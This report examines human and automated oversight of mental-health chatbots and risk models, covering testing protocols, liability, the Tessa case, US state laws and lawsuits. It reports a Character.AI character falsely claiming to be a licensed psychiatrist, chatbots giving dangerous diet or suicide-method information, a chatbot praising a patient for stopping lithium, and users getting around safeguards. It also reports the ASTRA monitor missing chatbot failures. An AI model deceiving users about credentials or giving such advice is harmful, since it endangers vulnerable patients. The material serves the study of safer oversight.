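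These experiments are consistent with the antidepressant study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which wrong recommendations lowered clinicians' scores. They also show why a staff survey is a poor test of oversight. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often very confident even when they missed its hidden errors. Many had made only general checks that couldn't have exposed those errors.

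Oversight may work better when checking is easy. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading. Sánchez suggests this is because a radiologist can quickly inspect the spot the software marks. Checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the clinic's nurse can check a flagged chat message more reliably than a risk score.

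Clinical notes are also relatively easy for the clinician to check. *For the record* (2026) reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were still hard to spot, because the reader has to remember something that isn't on the page. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so a clinic that allows one minute per note shouldn't expect the same improvement.

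People may also resist wrong advice more often if they commit to an opinion first. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to follow misleading advice. The clinic could apply this by mixing some unflagged patients into the nurse's list and hiding the scores. She would read each record and decide whether to call before seeing the model's prediction. This takes more time, but it could help her find patients the model missed.

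### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rely on software for long enough may become worse at the task it does. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, from four Polish endoscopy centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

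Differences in patients or season could explain some of this drop, and the study doesn't show whether it lasted. The possibility still matters for the clinic because a nurse who has used a risk list for two years may ask fewer questions of patients who aren't on it, and she is the person who is supposed to notice when the list is wrong. Sánchez proposes regularly checking how well staff perform unassisted, though nobody yet knows how often to check or how large a decline should cause concern.

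### Software that monitors the chatbot

Staff can't read every conversation, so developers have started to build separate software to monitor chatbots. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues developed one such monitor, ASTRA, at Rush University Medical Center and describe it in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (2026). ASTRA uses a version of GPT-5 to check whole conversations for eight problems, four in the user's messages and four in the chatbot's. The researchers argue for a separate monitor partly because users can persuade a model to break its own safety rules.

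Licensed clinicians wrote 100 conversations for the test, some with obvious dangers and some with subtle ones, and human raters decided which problems each contained. ASTRA found every case in which a user expressed thoughts of self-harm, with no false alarms. But it caught only 74% of the cases in which the chatbot handled such thoughts badly and 68% of the cases in which the chatbot was rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate.

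This pattern is a problem in a supervisor, because the chatbot's mistakes are what the clinic most needs it to catch. A patient isn't always overlooked when ASTRA misses a mistake, since it would still flag the user's own message. It made at least one error in 22 of the 100 conversations. Szoke and colleagues revised its instructions halfway through, but its sensitivity did not improve consistently.

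The results may be worse with real patients. The clinicians knew which eight problems they were writing about, so their conversations were probably clearer than real ones. ASTRA detected every case of self-harm in the test, but there were so few that its true sensitivity could be as low as 84%.

An automated monitor is useful because it can check every conversation at any hour, without fatigue. It makes problems easier to detect, but someone still has to read its alerts and reach the patient. The clinic also has to test the monitor, like any other tool, on conversations its developer hasn't seen.

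### A test protocol for the clinic

The clinic should test its oversight before launch and then every few months. Someone other than the supplier should run the tests, using invented patients whose records stay separate from real ones. A test should never delay a real alert. Staff should know that tests happen but not when, and some tests should take place on a Friday night or a Sunday morning.

To test oversight with planted errors, testers hold 30 conversations with the chatbot in which an invented patient is in danger, sometimes with only indirect signs. They check whether the filter sends an alert, whether someone opens it, and whether that person makes the right decision. If all 30 tests succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, so the clinic should keep running tests and adding the results to the total.

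For the risk model, the nurse reviews 40 invented records, 20 with a correct score and 20 with a wrong one. The wrong scores should include low scores for dangerous cases, because staff may find those hardest to catch. She also reviews a similar set of records without scores. If she makes better decisions without the scores, the clinic shouldn't use the model.

Sánchez warns that the overall override rate, meaning how often staff decide against the software's advice, is hard to interpret. A rate near zero may mean that staff accept everything or that the software is usually right, while a high rate may come from careful checking or from alert fatigue. Planted errors make the rate more informative. Suppose one nurse overrides 15 of the 20 wrong scores and 4 of the 20 correct ones, while another overrides 10 of each. Their overall rates are almost the same, but only the first nurse can tell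 good advice from bad.

Clinics should measure **time to contact** from when the patient sends the message until they are talking or texting with a person. The calculation should include patients whom nobody reaches. If staff reach 40 of 100 people within an hour, after an average of 20 minutes, and never reach the other 60, a supplier might report "20 minutes". The clinic should report that 40% had contact within the hour.

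The clinic should calculate the **share reached** both per alert and per person, because Sona's second phase looked better by one count than by the other. It should also list unreached patients who still use the chatbot, so staff can try to contact them through the chatbot or their therapist.

**A rule for stopping.** The director should write down the stopping rule before the first patient signs up, when nobody has a reason to defend the results. For example, she could require staff to reach at least 14 of the first 20 patients with urgent alerts within an hour. The nurse decides which alerts are urgent by reading the flagged passage before anyone tries to call. A service that reaches 85% of patients on average would fail this test about 2% of the time, while one that reaches 42%, like Sona's, would pass about 1% of the time.

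At about three real alerts a week, the first 20 would take roughly seven weeks to arrive, which is too long to wait if something is badly wrong. The clinic should therefore suspend the chatbot immediately if nobody opens an urgent alert within an hour, or if the filter misses a planted message with an explicit suicide plan. During a suspension, the clinic should stop new sign-ups and switch off free text, but keep the exercises available and tell current users whom to call. The chatbot should return to normal only after the clinic has found the cause and repeated the test that failed.

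## Deciding who answers for harm

Suppose the invented clinic passes all its tests. One Saturday, a patient with bipolar disorder tells the chatbot that she has stopped taking lithium and feels wonderful, and the chatbot congratulates her. The filter detects no sign of danger, so it sends no alert. Ten days later she is in hospital after a suicide attempt, and her family asks who is responsible.

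### The responsibility gap

People usually hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns its behaviour, there may be nobody who meets both conditions. He called this the responsibility gap. In the patient's case, the chatbot wrote the reply, but it can't lose a licence or pay damages. Its developers never chose those words, and the therapist who thought the chatbot would suit her couldn't have predicted them.

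The gap is much narrower for the decisions that led to the reply. The developers couldn't foresee this sentence, but they could foresee that a chatbot inclined to agree with users would sometimes praise a dangerous choice. Similarly, a carmaker is responsible for selling bad brakes even if it doesn't know whose will fail. Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, denied in 2021 that technology creates a special gap, partly because people can hold someone responsible in many ways besides blaming whoever acted.

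Compensation doesn't have to depend on blame. Courts can make a company pay for harm caused by some defective products without proof that anyone was careless. Even if nobody deserves blame for a chatbot's harmful reply, someone can still pay for the patient's care.

Courts are unlikely to hold the software itself responsible for harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from a man who had relied on wrong advice about fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him.

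### Developer, clinic, clinician or all three

The argument for holding the developer responsible is that it designed the system, has the test results and can correct a fault for every customer at once. But the developer doesn't know the patients, and a clinic might give the system to people the developer said shouldn't use it.

The clinic chose the tool, decided who could use it and set the number of staff on duty. It can also buy insurance and negotiate with the supplier, which no patient can do. But it often has to rely on what the supplier discloses.

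Lawmakers tend to start with the clinician, because the clinician knows the patient and has a licence to lose. But a person can be in charge on paper and have little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame and protect the company and the system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact and protects the driver. The clinic's nurse could easily end up in this position. The clinic's risk model is expected to miss 80 of the 200 patients who will come to serious harm, and she can't answer for people whose names never reached her. Even for the names she does see, experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers often miss the software's errors.

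Sharing responsibility matches the facts best, but each party may then blame the others. Suppose a court sets the patient's loss at $500,000 and finds the developer 60% and the clinic 40% at fault, and the developer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from the clinic. Under several liability, the clinic owes only $200,000 and the patient loses the other $300,000. US states differ on which rule applies.

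In a fair division of responsibility, each party should answer for the decisions it could have made differently. One of them should first answer to the patient in full, then settle with the others later. The clinic is best placed to do this because it already has a relationship with the patient.

### What went wrong with Tessa

It can be hard to find the person who had control, as the case of the chatbot Tessa shows. Researchers including Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis designed Tessa as a scripted chatbot to prevent eating disorders. In their trial of 700 women at high risk, concerns about weight and shape fell more among those who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. The company Cass ran the software, and the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered it to the public.

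NEDA also had a human helpline, which nearly 70,000 people contacted in a year. In March 2023, shortly after the helpline's staff voted to unionise, NEDA told them it would close the line. In May an activist named Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa and published its advice to lose weight, count calories and measure body fat, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried it and got similar answers. NEDA took Tessa offline within about a day of Maxwell's post.

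Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written this advice. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a 2022 upgrade had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, and that this was consistent with the contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had consulted NEDA about the change. Both were speaking to journalists and had reputations to protect, so their disagreement about the contract is unresolved.

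| Step | Who could have prevented the harm | How |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers hand over a tested, scripted chatbot | Researchers and NEDA | A contract that allows only the tested version |
| Cass adds generative replies | Cass | Testing with messages about dieting, and asking NEDA for written approval |
| The new version goes live | NEDA | Retesting after every update, which requires knowing about updates |
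| NEDA decides to close the helpline | NEDA's leadership | Keeping people available to anyone the chatbot failed |
| Tessa gives diet advice | Cass and NEDA | Regularly reading a sample of conversations |
| A user complains | NEDA | A contact who can check the conversation and suspend the chatbot the same day |

Cass had the most direct control over the replies, since it changed the software. But NEDA could have caught the problem without any technical knowledge by asking Tessa once a month how to lose weight. The responsibility gap explains very little here, because at nearly every step an identifiable organisation could have taken an ordinary precaution. NEDA told reporters that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that it hadn't seen such replies before. That is weak reassurance, because it depends on how many conversations anyone had read.

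### State laws on AI therapy

Several US states have passed laws that partly settle who answers for harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administration, notes and similar support, but they keep "full responsibility" for all its outputs.

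Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not call their systems therapists, counsellors or psychiatrists. Clinicians may use AI for administrative work but not in direct care.

Utah allows therapy chatbots but regulates them. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) limits what suppliers can do with personal information and requires disclosures to users. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the law covers generative chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy.

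| State | What it prohibits | What a professional must review | What users must be told | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts. Clinicians may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states | Every treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation that AI generates | Written notice of the AI and its purpose, with consent, if a session is recorded or transcribed | Up to $10,000 per violation |
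| Nevada | Purpose-built AI care, claims that AI can provide care, and clinicians' use of AI in direct care | The accuracy of AI-generated session notes and billing material | No notice to patients required | Up to $15,000 per violation for companies, professional discipline for clinicians |
| Utah | Selling or sharing users' health information, and targeting advertisements from what they type | No review of individual replies | That it is AI, before use, after seven days away and whenever a user asks | Up to $2,500 per violation |
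| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Nothing | Nothing | $5,000 per violation |
| Rhode Island | Much the same as Illinois | Treatment plans and therapeutic decisions stay with the clinician | Written consent for AI in recorded sessions | No fixed amount |

The Utah fine comes from the codified chapter, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025). Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118* explains that a supplier can defend itself against some licensing charges by showing that it wrote, maintained and followed a detailed safety policy, which must describe how licensed professionals were involved. No other state in the table gives suppliers a comparable reason to keep records.

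The entries for Tennessee and Rhode Island rely on *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey from the maker of a self-help app. It lists six states with laws aimed at AI therapy: the five in the table and Vermont, which passed a prohibition in June 2026. But *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven, leaving out Utah and adding Colorado and Maine.

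The lists disagree mainly because "ban" can mean different things. Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont prohibit the service itself. Tennessee prohibits only a claim about the service, so it doesn't belong on a list of bans, and Utah permits the service. Moen's survey omits Colorado and Maine, but it includes only laws he could read in an official version, so the omission doesn't show that they have no ban. The best-supported count is therefore four bans, with Colorado and Maine as likely additions. A clinic in either state should read the law itself before buying anything.

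In Illinois, the hypothetical clinic couldn't offer its chatbot, because the state's ban on "therapeutic communication" by AI covers emotional support and reassurance. The filter for suicidal thoughts might also be banned because it could count as detecting a mental state. In Nevada, the clinic would also need legal advice on its risk model, since a score that prompts a call about suicide is hard to describe as administrative.

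These bans affect general-purpose chatbots much less. ChatGPT isn't "specifically programmed" to provide therapy, and OpenAI doesn't sell it as therapy. Illinois and Nevada also exempt self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care. A supplier may therefore be able to keep selling the same software by calling it a wellness coach.

Fines under the Illinois and Nevada acts go to the state, and neither act gives patients a right to sue. An injured patient who wants compensation has to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

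### California's vetoed bill

California nearly joined the states with bans. Senate Bill 903 would have prohibited companies from offering or advertising therapy through a companion chatbot and limited how licensed professionals could use AI. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. LegiScan still lists the veto as awaiting Senate consideration, but California's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

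In Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the physician Azra Bihorac writes that Governor Newsom objected that the restrictions were too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results. He invited legislators to keep working on ways to protect professional judgement.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 2575, which may matter more for deciding who answers for harm. The bill would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding software, and limited a defendant's ability to escape liability by arguing that the clinician should have overridden a wrong output. Newsom objected to asking the state's Labor Commissioner to decide clinical questions, but according to Bihorac he didn't discuss the liability provision in his veto message. The problem that Elish describes can therefore still arise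 in California.

Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement and bars AI from independently doing work reserved for licensed people. As Bihorac points out, the law doesn't settle what happens to a clinician who resists a system that their employer has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

California gives some users of companion chatbots a right to sue. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Senate Bill 1119 requires independent child-safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent, bring a claim. An earlier law, Senate Bill 243, allows wider claims by people injured by violations. From July 2027, it also requires operators to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. The public will then know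 the number of referrals, but not how many people got help.

### Federal and European rules

The United States has no federal statute on AI therapy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. An app marketed as a treatment for depression falls within this definition, while one marketed for relaxation may not, even if both use the same model.

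In November 2025 the FDA asked its digital health advisers how it should evaluate generative AI devices for mental health, using the hypothetical example of a chatbot for adults with major depression. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but no generative ones for mental health. The clinic's director should ask any supplier that claims authorisation for the reference number and check the device's stated use in the FDA's public database.

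A product's legal category also determines who must report harm. Makers of medical devices must generally tell the FDA within 30 days about a death or serious injury that their product may have caused or contributed to. A company that sells a wellness chatbot has no such duty, so the clinic should write a reporting requirement into the contract.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, recognise automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This answers the crumple-zone objection, at least on paper, because an employer can't meet the duty simply by naming someone.

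EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most software that diagnoses or treats mental illness would be in the second group. A chatbot sold only for general wellbeing may not be subject to the oversight duty, but its provider still has to make clear that users are talking to AI.

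Compensation in the EU depends on other laws, including a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence, including for medically recognised damage to psychological health. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume some facts when the technology makes proof too difficult.

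### Lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn him into a dependent, sexualised relationship and that one had posed as a licensed psychotherapist. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including those that treated the app as a defective product. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech.

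That ruling meant only that the allegations, if true, could support a case. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused a death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death, arguing that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month. By August 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) was describing a wave of such cases.

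OpenAI's defence raises the question of how a company should expect its users to behave. Someone who gets around a safeguard has ignored a warning, which usually counts in the company's favour. But people in a suicidal crisis often reject help, and a company that knows more than a million of its users may be in that state each week can foresee this. The defence would be stronger if the safeguards were hard to evade than if users could get around them by rephrasing a question.

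In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for the unlicensed practice of medicine, in a case that doesn't depend on proving that anyone was injured. The state alleges that a character called Emilie told a state investigator that she was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. It asked the court to order the company to stop. Character.AI says that its characters are fictional and that it displays disclaimers. The investigator's conversation may prove what the character said, but the court must also decide whether a company practises medicine when its software plays a doctor.

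Character.AI's bankruptcy in October affects private and public cases differently. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company. A state can generally continue a case to enforce its regulations, so Pennsylvania could still seek an order, but it couldn't collect money outside the bankruptcy. Buyers in bankruptcy sales often take over a business free of many earlier claims. People with claims against Character.AI may therefore have to share what is left of the proceeds from a $32 million sale with other creditors, while the chatbots continue under a new owner.

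### The case for bans and the case against them

The strongest reason for a ban is that licensing makes a person responsible for the treatment. A psychotherapist has to qualify, keep records and answer to a board that can end their career. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's vetoed bill, argued in his office's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that AI "can be a tool" for professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". Supporters also doubted that chatbots can notice tone or do more than validate what a client says.

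The supporters included professional associations and a health workers' union, whose members could lose work to chatbots. That is a reason to check their examples carefully, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. Padilla's office listed Therabot among the "AI therapists" that companies were advertising, but Dartmouth's chatbot of that name is available only in approved studies.

Opponents think bans will leave people without help. Robert Boykin of TechNet, which represents technology companies, told the Associated Press that the California bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that speed up access to care. The California Hospital Association's *2026 senate appropriations committee suspense file outcomes* (2026) lists the association as opposed unless the bill was amended. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues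 that Nevada could prematurely deny its residents a safe and effective treatment.

The evidence does not establish that chatbots are "safe and effective", since the best trial had a team monitoring the chatbot and excluded people with suicidal thoughts. But opponents of a ban are right that it can stop researchers from finding out whether they are. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exemption for clinical research, with safeguards for participants. Without an exemption, researchers in Illinois may be unable to run trials that could justify changing the law.

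The bans may also push people towards general-purpose chatbots, which the laws barely restrict. The Illinois ban has worked if residents see a therapist instead, but those who turn to ChatGPT have replaced one unsupervised chatbot with another that its makers didn't design for treatment. Nobody knows yet which response is more common.

A law against claiming to be a therapist is easier to defend. It takes away nothing patients need, and it would apply to characters like Emilie. For the service itself, Utah's approach of allowing it with conditions seems better than a ban, but the conditions are too weak for patients at serious risk. Requiring that someone respond to signs of danger, and that deaths and serious injuries be reported, would protect these patients more than another notice that the chatbot is software.

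### Who does what at the invented clinic

If the clinic is in a state that allows both of its tools, it first has to define an incident so that staff know what to report. For the chatbot, the director counts any death, suicide attempt or psychiatric admission within 30 days of a conversation, whether or not anyone thinks the chatbot contributed. She also counts any reply that a clinician judges dangerous and any urgent alert that nobody opens within an hour. For the risk model, an incident is serious harm to a patient it didn't flag, or to a flagged patient whom nobody reached.

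| Responsibility | Suicide-risk model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Approves it | The medical director, in writing, after seeing results for each group | The medical director for the clinic, and a therapist for each patient |
| Monitors it | The named clinician, every month | The nurse and the night service for alerts, and the named clinician for samples of conversations |
| Reports incidents | The named clinician tells the director and the supplier within one working day | Whoever finds the incident tells the named clinician at once, who tells the supplier the same day |
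| Reports to a regulator | The supplier if the law requires it, with a copy to the clinic | The same, and the director checks that it has happened |
| Tells the patient or family | The patient's own clinician, with the director present after a death or serious injury | The same |
| Compensates | The clinic and its insurer first, then the supplier for its share | The same |
| Can switch it off | The named clinician or the director, without asking the supplier | The same, and the night service's lead can suspend it until morning |

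Each role needs a deputy to cover when the named clinician is away. The clinic should promise in writing that nobody will be penalised for overriding or suspending a tool in good faith, even if the tool was working properly. This would give its staff some of the protection that California's governor vetoed.

The promise to pay first is worth little if the clinic can't afford to keep it. Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. If the fees are $60,000 and the supplier's share of a claim is $300,000, the clinic has to pay the other $240,000. The director should negotiate a higher cap for injuries to patients, ask for proof of the supplier's insurance, and check that the clinic's own policy covers AI.

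In the case of the patient who stopped taking lithium, the ward calls her psychiatrist, who reports an incident because the patient used the chatbot within the past 30 days. The named clinician first makes the supplier preserve the conversation, which is the main evidence. The supplier would otherwise delete it after 30 days because no filter flagged it. The clinician then reads it, sees that the chatbot congratulated her, and suspends free-text chat while staff test how the chatbot replies to other patients who say they have stopped their medication.

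The psychiatrist tells the patient, and her family if she agrees, what the chatbot wrote and that no other person saw it. The supplier has to explain why the chatbot wrote in support of stopping lithium and why the filter didn't flag it. The director has to explain why the clinic's tests didn't include such a message, and why a therapist considered the chatbot suitable for someone whose illness could make her stop treatment. The nurse isn't accountable because she received no alert.
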